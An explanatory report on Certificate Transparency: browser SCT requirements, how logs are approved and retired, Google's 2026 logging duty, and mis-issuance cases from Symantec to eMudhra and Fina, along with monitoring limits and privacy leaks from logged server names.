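Other software followed much later. In February 2021, Chrome on Android still did not enforce logging. O'Brien (2021), in *Chrome CT 2021 Plans*, attributed this partly to the lack of a quick way to send updated log lists to phones. Mozilla turned on enforcement in desktop Firefox in February 2025. Android 16, released that June, added a built-in check to the operating system. Google's *Android Certificate Transparency Policy* sets the same numerical requirements as Chrome's, but the check protects only apps that enforce it.

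### How many SCTs, and from whom?

Chrome now requires two SCTs for a certificate valid for 180 days or less, and three for a longer one. Each must come from a different log, and at least two must come from different operators. Apple's rule, as Wilson posted it, requires the same numbers. It ensures that at least two operators are represented by counting no more than one SCT from any operator when two are required, and no more than two when three are required.

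The three-SCT rule will soon apply to no new certificates because maximum certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. According to Feisty Duck's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, the industry planned to cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, then to 100, and to 47 in March 2029.

At least one SCT inside a certificate must come from a log that Chrome still accepts at the time of the check. The others may come from logs that Chrome has since retired, as long as those SCTs were issued before the retirement. SCTs that a server sends separately must come from logs that Chrome still accepts, because the server can replace them without a new certificate.

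A browser stops enforcing CT if its list of logs gets too old, because it would otherwise reject good certificates from newer logs that aren't on its list. Google publishes a new list every day, and Chrome stops enforcing CT after 70 days without an update. Firefox has the same limit. In *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, a thread started by Tong (2026), Apple's Bailey Basile put the limit for Apple devices at 60 days. A browser that passes its limit will accept an unlogged certificate, so an attacker could in principle get around the check by blocking updates for long enough.

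Apple started requiring the third SCT for certificates issued from 21 April 2021. It had announced the change in September 2020 and confirmed it in February 2021, but GoDaddy, a large CA, kept issuing some certificates with too few SCTs. Rob Stradling, of the certificate search site crt.sh, found 76,376 long-lived GoDaddy precertificates that appeared in fewer than three logs, according to SSLMate's *Tens of Thousands of GoDaddy Certificates Will Break in macOS 11.4*.

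SSLMate, a company that sells certificates and monitors the logs, found at least 504 faulty certificates from GlobalSign. All were valid for a little over 182 days, so GlobalSign apparently read "180 days" as six months. GlobalSign learned of the problem on 23 April, two days after the rule took effect, according to its *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021).

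Apple's next software updates, iOS 14.6 and macOS 11.4, would reject the certificates, so customers who wanted their sites to work on Apple devices would need new ones. Apple therefore did not need to investigate or fine either company. Outsiders could count most of the failures themselves because the precertificates were in the logs.

### How a log gets onto the list, and how it comes off

An SCT counts only if the browser maker has approved the log that issued it. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator opens a public application and declares that it is independent of the existing operators. Google then tests the log much as it monitors those already in Chrome. It also asks the operator to accept a Google root so that it can submit its own test certificates.

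A log that passes becomes "qualified", and Google adds it to the list in Chrome. CAs still cannot rely on it everywhere, because some older copies of Chrome do not have the updated list. The log becomes "usable" once every copy has either received the new list or passed the ten-week limit and stopped checking. Apple waits at least 74 days before marking a qualified log usable.

Apple requires logs to be available 99 per cent of the time and to accept every root in Apple's root store. It allows older-style logs up to 24 hours to add a certificate, but static logs must do so within a minute. Apple and Google keep separate lists of logs and sometimes make different decisions. SSLMate's table of logs includes several that Apple had qualified while their applications to Chrome were still open.

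An operator can make a log read-only before closing it. Google then publishes the log's final size so monitors can check that it doesn't grow afterwards. If a log seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules, Google retires it. Google treats such failures as the most severe kind because it cannot tell an accident from deliberate cheating.

In May 2020, DigiCert announced that someone might have compromised the signing key of one of its logs. Apple retired the log and stopped accepting its SCTs dated after a set time on 4 May. Anyone who had stolen the key could still have backdated an SCT, but a certificate carrying it would also have needed an SCT from a log that Apple still trusted.

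SCTs issued before a log is retired can still count, so websites do not all have to replace their certificates when a log fails. This makes it much easier for a browser maker to act quickly.

### Why every certificate once needed a Google log

Until April 2022, Chrome required at least one SCT from a log run by Google. In CT's early years there were few other operators, and nobody knew how reliable they would be. The rule also kept two outside operators from colluding to hide a certificate, because Google had to promise to publish it in its own log too.

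CAs could not issue certificates that worked in Chrome if Google's logs were down. A participant in *Security Research*, a thread on the Let's Encrypt community forum, called the requirement to use Google's logs a single point of failure for all CAs and cited a November 2018 outage that had stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates. The requirement also made everyone else trust Google, which had to trust only itself.

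O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that the rule would no longer apply to certificates issued from 15 April that year. He explained that logs had become more reliable, Chrome could respond quickly when one failed, and SCT auditing was in place. Chrome replaced the rule with a requirement for two different log operators. It also adopted Apple's requirement of three SCTs for longer-lived certificates. Most CAs already followed Apple's rule because they wanted their certificates to work on both companies' products.

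Old copies of Chrome would have rejected certificates without a Google SCT, so Google had set them to stop enforcing CT altogether shortly before it dropped that requirement. Google gave up its veto over issuance, but its browser, auditing and list of approved logs remained central to the system.

### What changed in June 2026

Even with the SCT check, a CA could sign an unlogged certificate for a customer who did not need it to work in Chrome or Safari. Any software that trusted the CA but did not look for SCTs would accept the certificate. Some customers asked for unlogged certificates to keep their domain names private.

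DigiCert (2026) told its customers that this option would end on 1 June because Google required CAs to log all precertificates and final certificates by 15 June. Yet the change history in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) mentions only "encouraging support for the Certificate Transparency ecosystem", which sounds voluntary.

DigiCert is right that logging became compulsory, but it overstates what CAs must log. From 15 June 2026, a CA in Chrome's root store must put every website precertificate in at least one log that Chrome recognises before it issues the corresponding certificate. The policy uses MUST for this rule, which in technical standards means an absolute requirement, but SHOULD for logging final certificates, which allows a CA to depart from the rule for a good reason. "Encouraging" fairly describes the rule on final certificates and the request that CAs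 contribute to the health and diversity of the logs, but not the rule on precertificates.

The difference matters little in practice because a precertificate has the same contents as the planned certificate. But the compulsory clause covers only precertificates, so on a literal reading, a CA would not violate it by signing a certificate without first making a precertificate. Google probably did not intend this, and DigiCert treats the duty as covering every public website certificate.

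The new duty works differently from the SCT check:

| | Chrome's SCT check | The logging duty in policy 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Certificates that websites show to Chrome | All website precertificates from CAs in Chrome's root store |
| **Requires** | Two or three SCTs, from at least two operators | An entry in one recognised log before the CA issues the certificate |
| **Who enforces it** | The browser, at each connection | Google's root program, once it learns of a breach |
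| **Penalty** | The site does not load | A public incident report, and possibly restrictions on the CA or removal of its root |

A CA can therefore satisfy the duty by using one log and still sell a certificate that Chrome rejects. Google's two policies are consistent. A CA may still issue a certificate with too few SCTs, but it must now record every precertificate in at least one log.

Google may have trouble finding violations, because the logs don't show which certificates are missing. Someone has to come across an unlogged certificate elsewhere, or an auditor has to find it in the CA's records. The new rule is also little use against an intruder like the one at DigiNotar, who would ignore it, so the SCT check remains the main protection against such an attack. The rule mainly stops honest CAs from keeping certificates private at a customer's request.

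CAs do take the root program's other demands seriously. They must publish a report on any breach of them, however small its effect. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt reported that it had missed another deadline in policy 1.8 because it had not added a statement to its own policy document saying that it followed Google's rules (aaron, 2026).

### Who checks the browser makers?

Google and Apple require CAs to work in public but keep wide discretion. Google includes logs in Chrome at its "sole discretion" and may remove them "at any time, and for any reason". It also claims "sole discretion" over its root store decisions. Apple likewise reserves the right to reject or retire any log.

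This arrangement has been fast. Google took 21 months, including the six-month delay, to go from announcing the general requirement to enforcing it, and needed no treaty or statute. Google can make small changes much faster. In March 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026) gave about six weeks' notice that Chrome would stop accepting SCTs delivered by a third route, which was used in fewer than one in ten million connections.

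The rule also applies equally to CAs in any country, whether run by a small company or the US government. Conventional oversight can be much weaker, as the Dutch audits of DigiNotar showed. A browser can reject a certificate without first persuading a regulator to act.

Outsiders influence some of Google's and Apple's decisions. The 2017 delay followed their objections. Google also proposed removing root certificates after seven years, then extended the limit to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying the data, according to its *Moving Forward, Together*. The two companies also limit each other to some extent, because neither can relax a rule for CAs while the other still enforces it. Either can still impose a stricter rule on the whole industry, as Apple did in 2021.

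However, neither company has to accept an objection that a CA or log operator raises in consultation. Neither company's published policy provides for an independent appeal. A wrongly rejected log operator can argue its case on a public mailing list, but the company that rejected it decides whether to reverse the decision. The operator cannot easily do without that company's approval, because CAs have little use for a log whose SCTs do not count in Chrome or on Apple's devices.

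Power over the system is also concentrated in a few organisations. Google makes the most popular browser, approves logs for it, runs logs of its own, monitors the others, and operates a CA. In a 2025 talk on Chrome's monitoring, Acer thanked eight organisations: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. All eight run logs, and at least half are also CAs.

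This overlap weakens the two-operator rule. Chrome does not require both operators to be independent of the issuing CA. A dishonest CA with its own approved log could supply one SCT itself and would need only one other operator's help to hide a false certificate.

Google also prohibits app developers from using Chrome's list of logs to enforce CT in their own apps without written permission. Some did so anyway, and their apps broke when Google changed the list, which made it harder for Google to update Chrome safely. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* announced that the company would freeze the copies of the list that such apps use. From July 2026, Google would also deliberately break the apps for up to four hours at a time to alert developers it could not otherwise reach.

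As a last resort, Google offered these developers two imitation logs that record nothing and whose private keys anyone can download. An app that relies on them will accept any certificate with two SCTs signed with those keys, so its users lose the protection of CT. Google advised developers to use the checks built into Android and Apple's systems instead. It had a sound safety reason for this advice, but even developers who want to enforce public logging now depend more on Google and Apple as a result.

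The need for speed justifies some of this discretion. If an attacker may have a log's signing key, Google should be able to retire the log without waiting for a hearing. It needs unreviewable power less when it turns down a new operator or judges a CA's explanation of an incident. An outside panel could review even urgent decisions afterwards, but independent members would be hard to find because many of the people who understand these systems work for browser makers, CAs or log operators.

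## What mis-issuance did the logs expose, and what went unnoticed?

Symantec was one of the largest CAs on the web when a log entry first exposed mis-issuance by the company. In January 2015 its certificates made up more than 30 per cent of all valid ones, according to Google's Chrome team. Two and a half years later, Google and Mozilla had settled on a plan to stop trusting everything its old systems had issued. The logs prompted this, but much of the evidence against Symantec came out only because people who had read the logs kept asking questions.

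### A test certificate for google.com

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an extended-validation precertificate for google.com and www.google.com. Google had not requested it. Four days later, Google announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) that it had found the entry in the logs. The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think its users had been at risk, but it blocked the key in Chrome.

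Luckily for Google, the testers had picked an extended-validation certificate, the only kind Chrome required to be logged at the time. An ordinary certificate for google.com could have stayed out of the logs.

On 2 October Symantec published its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015). After reviewing more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995, it counted 23 for names whose owners had not authorised them: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera and ten for three organisations it did not name. Symantec maintained that the certificates had never left its laboratories and that its testing tool had destroyed the private keys needed to use them.

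Symantec's initial count of mis-issued certificates proved incomplete within a week. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and a few minutes of work, and sent them to the other root programs on 6 October. Symantec reopened its investigation and, on 12 October, added 164 certificates for names belonging to 76 other owners, and a much larger number for unregistered domains. CAs had been allowed to issue certificates for unregistered domains until April 2014, and Symantec had not updated its testing policy when the rule changed.

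Even these figures varied. Kathleen Wilson (2015) of Mozilla first gave the number of certificates for unregistered domains as 3,073, in a public discussion she opened under the title *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*. Symantec cut it to 2,548 within a day. (Sleevi's post has 2,458, probably the same number with two digits swapped.) Rob Stradling, then at Comodo, a rival CA, went through the list of 164 and counted 184.

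Stradling also looked up the serial numbers on that list in crt.sh, the certificate search site. Symantec's report had mentioned only one test certificate in the public logs, the one for google.com, but he found several others. In his employer's old web crawl records, he found two more from the list that had been used on public websites in 2011 and 2013. Symantec replied that those two had been properly issued, which meant that its list of bad certificates included good ones. Symantec therefore had trouble saying which certificates it had issued wrongly, and a competitor could show this from public records.

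Still, most of the roughly 2,700 certificates in the October update came from Symantec's own files rather than the logs. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding them, because CAs did not yet have to log ordinary certificates. Sleevi thought that logging those too would have revealed much more about the problem and might have exposed it sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and warned that Chrome might otherwise show visitors an error. It also demanded an outside security audit and an explanation of why Symantec had missed the certificates that Google found.

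Mozilla set similar conditions. Wilson's *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs* tracked how Symantec met them. The company hired the accounting firm Deloitte to look for further mis-issuance among the roughly 2.18 million Symantec certificates active in November 2015. Deloitte scored the certificates for risk, read the paperwork for the riskiest and sampled the rest. Meanwhile, a few new test certificates turned up. Symantec had added a check on the domain names in such certificates, but it ran after the system had signed them.

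### The partner in Korea

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, posted the results of another log search to Mozilla's public policy list. He had found certificates with implausible contents, such as "test" in place of a company name. *Issue T*, Symantec's later account for Mozilla, puts the total at about 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs and traces 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean company that checked applicants and issued certificates under Symantec's name.

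Ayer counted fewer bad certificates than Symantec did, telling SearchSecurity that he had found 108 (*Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*). Nine contained at least one domain name that nobody had validated, and the other 99 contained an unvalidated company name. The counts differ mainly because Symantec's includes 21 certificates from 2010 to 2012, while Ayer's all dated from July 2016 or later, just after Google's special requirement took effect. Google had imposed that requirement as punishment for the first incident, and it probably helped to expose the second.

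A certificate for "test" looks wrong to anyone, but the certificates for example.com needed further checking. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates* reports that Ayer confirmed they were unauthorised.

An outsider could learn from the logs which names Symantec's keys had certified and when, but not that CrossCert was involved, because certificates from Symantec's partners looked no different from Symantec's own. Symantec itself disclosed CrossCert's role and the reason for the mis-issuance. A week after Ayer's post, Symantec (2017) explained that its software had flagged nearly all the recent orders because they contained the word "test", but CrossCert's managers had overridden the flags. Most of the certificates belonged to a service that CrossCert had launched, without consulting Symantec, to let customers try out a certificate before buying one.

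Symantec first argued that the auditors could not have caught this. Ernst & Young's Korean firm had given CrossCert a clean report for the year to June 2016, and all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016. But when Symantec looked more closely, it found that the audit had, to save money, left out some of the signing keys CrossCert could use, and that the auditors had not mentioned this in their report. It also found gaps in CrossCert's records of how it had checked applicants.

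Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a long public list of Symantec's failings, describes further problems that emerged once the browser makers asked about the company's other partners. Three companies besides CrossCert could issue certificates in Symantec's name. At one of them, Certsuperior, inadequately trained staff had been issuing certificates on an insecure network, and its audits before 2016 had come from an unlicensed auditor. Another, Certisur, had apparently never been audited against the CA industry's baseline rules for website certificates. Symantec had relied mainly on audits to supervise all four partners, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the records of overridden flags. Mozilla concluded that the other three had avoided a case like CrossCert's by luck.

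In March 2017 the Chrome team announced that the count had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. The new figure seems to cover every certificate the four partners had issued, whether or not it was known to be false, because nobody could now be confident that the partners had carried out the required checks. Mozilla's counts support this reading, with more than 10,000 certificates for CrossCert and more than 20,000 for the other three. Symantec objected that it had seen no evidence of problems with the certificates from those three, and it preferred to re-check them all and revoke only the faulty ones.

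### Loss of trust in stages

Chrome's team first proposed to cap the validity of Symantec certificates at 33 months and lower the cap to nine months over several releases. Website owners complained that they could not tell from this when their sites would break. Under the final plan, which Google published in July 2017, Chrome 66, due around 17 April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016. Chrome 70, due around 23 October 2018, would reject everything else from Symantec's old systems. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) told owners how to replace their certificates in time, and reported that Symantec intended to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Mozilla scheduled the same two steps for Firefox in May and October 2018.

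The first cut-off is the day Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued. Markham (2017), who handled the matter for Mozilla, explained in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* that browser makers could see much better what the company had issued after that date. Because outsiders could inspect these later certificates, they remained trusted for about six months longer than the earlier ones.

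Some website owners thought the plan unjust. One wrote in the Chrome team's public discussion that it would hurt tens of thousands of innocent sites over procedural failings, and that probably no Symantec certificate would ever harm anyone. Another participant replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nothing it has signed can be relied on. The site owner had a point, since Google's case rested on risk and not on any known attack. But a browser cannot tell a properly checked certificate from a carelessly checked one, so it cannot exempt honest sites individually. The final plan did give them nearly nine months before the first deadline.

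Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within a week but moved more slowly against Symantec, partly because there was no known attack in Symantec's case and partly because Symantec was so large. Firefox's usage data showed that Symantec certificates accounted for 42 per cent of its certificate checks, so an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. Browser makers still find it much harder to punish a large CA than a small one, even though a public record can expose both as readily.

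### Hijacked registries and guessable keys

Two cases from October 2026 show other uses for the logs. In the first, attackers deceived CAs by hijacking the registries that run the national domains of three countries and territories, and obtained certificates for several Google domains (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains*). CAs usually look a name up in the domain name system to test whether an applicant controls it. Whoever controls the registry can point the name at their own machine and pass the test, and the CA's records will show nothing wrong.

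An auditor reading those records would have found nothing wrong, but someone comparing the log entries with the domain names' real owners could have spotted the problem. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that an examination of the logs identified 32 unauthorised certificates connected with the hijacks, which affected Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes the disclosure to Google.

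The second case concerned certificates that did not exist. On 17 October 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne sent the root programs a short message signed with the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to the CA eMudhra. Only eMudhra should have been able to produce those signatures. Each private key should have been a random number of up to 116 digits. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reports on the incident, lists the numbers eMudhra used instead: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

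These private keys were so small that an attacker could guess them without breaking into anything. A public key is calculated from a private key, and the calculation is easy in that direction but infeasible in reverse. An attacker could run it on 1, 2, 3 and upward, comparing each result with the public key in the certificate. None of the eight keys needed more than 237 attempts. Helme (2026) recovered all of them, as described in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*. Anyone with these keys could sign a certificate for any website.

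The keys had been vulnerable since eMudhra created the certificates in April 2025, so an attacker could have used them for a year and a half. The logs provide evidence of whether anyone did, which the DigiNotar investigators never had. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website that documents the incident, reports that the logs contain no entries for these intermediates in that period. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari require SCTs and would have rejected an unlogged certificate, so their users could not have been attacked in this way, assuming that no two log operators had helped an attacker hide an entry. That assumption seems fair because nobody was known to have discovered the flaw.

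The empty logs are no reassurance about the many programs that trust the same roots but do not check for SCTs, because an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against them. Browser and operating system makers blocked the eight certificates within three days of Wayne's message. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes from the news site Ars Technica, expected the rest of the clean-up to be enormous, because household devices, forgotten servers and abandoned software carry their own copies of the list of trusted CAs.

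Monitoring would not have revealed the flaw either, because a site owner's monitor looks for new certificates in the owner's name, and there were none. Finding the flaw required examining eMudhra's keys, which apparently nobody did for 18 months.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which runs a free service there that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Millions of devices use the service, many over an encrypted connection, which requires a certificate naming the address itself. Fina logged the certificates throughout this period, but Cloudflare did not find out about them until September 2025.

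Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and most of the domain names listed alongside 1.1.1.1 were unregistered. Whatever the purpose, Fina had failed at a CA's main job by signing certificates for an address without checking who controlled it.

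Cloudflare's timeline also suggests that Fina had many chances to notice:

| Time before Fina revoked the certificate | Number of certificates |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 minutes | 4 |
| 33 minutes | 1 |
| 19 to 42 days | 4 |
| Until Cloudflare complained | 3 |

Fina revoked nine of the twelve certificates before anyone complained. It revoked three of them within five minutes of one another on 6 November 2024, and issued another certificate four months later. The staff who revoked the certificates evidently knew about them, but may not have known that the address belonged to someone else.

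To exploit one of these certificates, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said that the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's devices did not trust Fina, but Windows software that relied on Microsoft's root store did. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 on the wider internet. It could not rule out interception closer to the victim, such as on a hotel's wireless network, which it would not have seen.

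An impostor at 1.1.1.1 could see which sites a victim looked up and send the victim to the wrong machine, but that machine would still need a false certificate to pose as the victim's bank or email provider. The attack would be a serious breach of privacy and a useful first step in a larger one. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on internet security, overstates it by describing it as giving control over all of a victim's secure web sessions.

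### Why Cloudflare did not notice

Cloudflare was about as well placed as anyone to catch this. It operates CT logs, and it runs a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It blamed itself for three failures:

- **No alerts for addresses.** The monitor matched domain names. It did not raise alerts for certificates issued to a numerical address such as 1.1.1.1.
- **Too little filtering.** Cloudflare manages so many names, and orders so many certificates for them, that staff could not keep up with reviewing alerts by hand.
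- **Alerts switched off.** Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

The first was a software gap that engineers could close once they knew about it. The other two were stages of a single problem, the volume of alerts, which would have remained even if the monitor had handled IP addresses perfectly. An alert about Fina's certificate would have arrived among a great many about legitimate ones.

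Outsiders then struggled to alert Cloudflare. Somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum, on 1 September 2025. Early on 2 September, someone sent a report through Cloudflare's programme for people who find security flaws, but the staff who sorted incoming reports misjudged it. They misjudged a second report the next morning too. Cloudflare's engineers finally noticed a message on a public mailing list about CT, about 30 hours after the first report. Cloudflare declared an incident just over an hour later and alerted Fina and Microsoft within minutes. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

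Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" because most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not ask for SCTs. That software would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs, and the person on Hacker News would then have had nothing to find. Fina seemed to regard the publication as part of its mistake, but Cloudflare stressed that publishing test certificates is not an error. Cloudflare urged the makers of root stores to require logging from every CA they trust, and it began work on bringing the SCT check to software other than browsers.

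Unmitigated Risk also blames the auditors. It cites a norm of sampling roughly 3 per cent of a CA's certificates, and argues that repeated audits should have turned up at least one of the twelve. This is too optimistic, because a random 3 per cent sample would have only about a 31 per cent chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of including any of them. A monitor that reads every entry does not depend on sampling, which is why Unmitigated Risk still regards CT as worth strengthening despite the failure.

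### Who reads the logs?

Anyone reading the logs can use software to detect some kinds of mis-issuance, such as a missing field, a forbidden setting or too few valid SCTs, without knowing anything about the site. Ayer does this regularly. His *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, for example, describes CAs that relied on new logs before both Apple and Chrome had accepted them, so their customers' certificates would not work everywhere.

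An unauthorised certificate can be correctly formed, in which case only the domain's owner can recognise that it is unauthorised. *Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build such systems, compares an unwatched log to a shop's security cameras with nobody watching the screens. The recording helps establish how the thief got in, but only after the goods have been stolen.

A domain's owner can misjudge whether a certificate for its own name was authorized. Late in 2024, a certificate for google.com appeared in the logs, issued by a Brazilian CA under the government-run ICP-Brasil scheme, which Microsoft trusted but the other big browser makers did not. Ayer called it "presumably-unauthorized" in a post that Tsai (2024) republished in *Microsoft-Trusted ICP-Brasil Certificate for google.com*. Hochstrasser's formal complaint to Mozilla, *ICP-Brasil*, noted that Google's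 published instructions allowed only Google's own CA to issue certificates for the name. Participants in the discussion then noticed that the certificate named Google's payments subsidiary in Brazil. A commenter, apparently from Google, later conceded that the request had been legitimate and that an internal miscommunication had led the company to treat it as an error.

The complaint had some basis. An automated check had found several faults in the certificate's format, participants asked how the CA had issued it despite Google's instructions, and the CA eventually revoked it. But one of the most capable readers of the logs had misidentified an entry for its own most important domain.

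Most domain owners can't read every log entry, because CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz and Künnemann. An owner who only searches for example.com has to trust the search service to leave nothing out. The transparency.dev guide mentions a data structure, the verifiable map, that would let a service prove that its search results are complete.

A few kinds of reader do most of the monitoring. Very large site owners watch for their own names, and Google found the 2015 precertificate within four days. Smaller owners subscribe to a commercial service such as SSLMate's or Cloudflare's, or search crt.sh, which the CA Sectigo provides for free. Cloudflare has its own monitor, but its team used crt.sh to investigate the Fina certificates. These services save owners from reading the logs themselves, but owners who rely on a service will miss any certificate it fails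 to report. A customer who relied on Cloudflare's alerts for an IP address would have missed a false certificate just as Cloudflare did.

People who check other people's certificates, such as Ayer, Stradling and whoever first noticed Fina's, found a good share of the known cases. They tend to work in the industry and can recognize a bad certificate, but they have no duty to protect the names involved, and they look when and where they choose. CrossCert's recent certificates had been accumulating for six months when Ayer searched for them, and Fina's had been accumulating for eighteen months when someone noticed them.

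Root programs have the strongest reason to search the logs systematically, since they decide which CAs to trust. Google's engineers did this in 2015 and showed that Symantec's first count was wrong. The blog Unmitigated Risk argues that Microsoft does too little and should automatically monitor the logs for misuse by the CAs in its store. Microsoft trusts well over a hundred CAs, including some that the other big root programs have not accepted, and Fina and ICP-Brasil were both in that group. Automatic monitoring would catch malformed certificates and obvious test data like Fina's, but Microsoft would still have to ask a small business whether a well-made certificate in its name was legitimate.

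### Too many alerts

Certificate Transparency depends on domain owners recognising their own certificates, and most of the alerts they receive are about certificates they already have. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, describe this problem at Cloudflare, whose alert service covers more than 650,000 customer domains. Cloudflare also obtains certificates for its customers and renews some as often as every 60 days, and for years every renewal triggered an e-mail. One customer turned off the alerts for all their sites and admitted that they had already stopped reading them.

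Shorter certificate lifetimes will make this worse. If a company has 1,000 certificates that each last about a year, its monitor reports about 1,000 new certificates annually. At the 47-day maximum planned for 2029, it will report nearly 7,800, or more than 20 a day. A false certificate would be one message among thousands that look much the same, and the person checking them would have learned from experience to assume they are fine.

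Cloudflare's remedy is to exclude from its alerts the certificates it can account for. This was difficult because the alert system, which reads the logs, sees the precertificate first, while the ordering system receives only the finished certificate, some time later. A fingerprint of the certificate's contents would reach the ordering records too late to stop the first alert.

The engineers chose to identify certificates by their public key, which exists before anything goes to a log and is the same in the precertificate and the final certificate. Cloudflare makes a new key pair for every order and now records a hash of the public key immediately. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system hashes its public key and e-mails the customer only if that hash is not on record.

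This filter is sound because an impostor cannot use a certificate without the matching private key. If a CA issued an unauthorised certificate containing one of Cloudflare's own public keys, the filter would hide it, but only Cloudflare could use it. However, an intruder in Cloudflare's ordering system could add their own key to the list and suppress alerts for certificates containing it.

The filter works because Cloudflare both obtains the certificates and reads the logs. If customers obtain a certificate elsewhere and upload it, Cloudflare has no record of the key and still sends the alert. A large organisation that wanted to filter alerts for all its certificates this way would need an up-to-date record of every key that its departments, subsidiaries and contractors use. Google has its own CA and its own monitor, but it evidently had no such record for its payments business in Brazil.

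## What does publishing every certificate give away?

Certificate Transparency made server names public along with certificates, because a certificate has to name the server it is for. Suppose the owner of example.com sets up a test server at staging.example.com. Only people who connect to that server need to see its certificate. But once a CA has logged it, anyone can read the name and the date, and nobody can take them down again. (The logs record websites and not visits, so visitors' privacy is at stake only in SCT auditing.)

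### Products, customers and usernames

Some names are useful to an attacker in themselves. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) counted the labels in front of domain names in all certificates logged by late April 2018. The most common labels were "www" and "mail", but "webdisk" and "cpanel", which point to control panels where an attacker can try passwords, each appeared in more than 8 million names.

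These labels also made it easier to guess other names. Scheitle and colleagues combined common labels with a large list of domains to make 210.7 million plausible names, and looked each one up. Some domains answer for any name, so they also tried a random name in each domain and discounted the domains that answered. That left 18.8 million real names that were new to them, and all but 1.1 million of these were also missing from a large public list. So even if an owner keeps a server's name out of the logs, others can guess it if it uses a common label.

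*When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent* (Roberts and Levin, 2019) looked for business secrets and personal details in certificates from the logs and from internet scans. Discovery, the television company, obtained its first certificate for a name containing "samsungtv" in October 2017, eight months before it released an app for Samsung televisions. More than 4,000 organisations could be identified as customers of a Microsoft security product because its server names often included the customer's name. An attacker could learn from this what some of those companies used to defend themselves. Where a site obtained a separate certificate for each user, a competitor could chart the site's growth from the certificates' dates.

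Other entries exposed individuals. IBM's database service Compose built server names from customers' email addresses, and Roberts and Levin recovered 5,861 of these addresses. A multi-level marketing company gave its sales representatives sites under their own names, so the logs permanently connect at least 376 people with the company, including any who have since left. The companies could have avoided this by choosing less revealing names, but Roberts and Levin thought it unclear whether administrators knew that the logs were permanent.

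### How quickly do strangers arrive?

Researchers study who uses the logs by setting up honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to record who contacts them. They usually give a decoy a random name that nobody could guess and get a certificate for it. Anyone who then looks up that name almost certainly got it from a log, directly or second-hand.

Scheitle and colleagues ran such a test in 2018. *Certifiably Vulnerable* (Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) added a control group of identical servers whose certificates never went to a log. *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis) reports a study on a much larger scale. *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (Tanveer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has the newest data, collected from decoy networks at an internet provider in southern Asia.

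| Experiment | Period | Certificates | First contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheitle and colleagues | April to May 2018 | 11 random names | Name lookup after 73 to 197 seconds; web request after 59 minutes at the earliest |
| Pletinckx and colleagues | March to September 2021 | Random names, renewed every 60 days | Name lookup after 23 seconds; web request after 84 seconds |
| Kondracki and colleagues | November 2021 to January 2022 | 4,657 | Web request after 5.9 minutes on average, 12 seconds at the earliest |
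| Tanveer and colleagues | July 2023 to April 2024 | Decoy domains and 50 subdomain names | First scanner after 7 seconds |

The people watching the logs had probably become faster by 2021. The handful of decoys that year got a web request within a minute and a half, while the quickest of the eleven certificates in 2018 took an hour to get one. The fastest times from experiments with thousands of certificates exaggerate the trend, because a larger experiment has more chances of a very early visitor.

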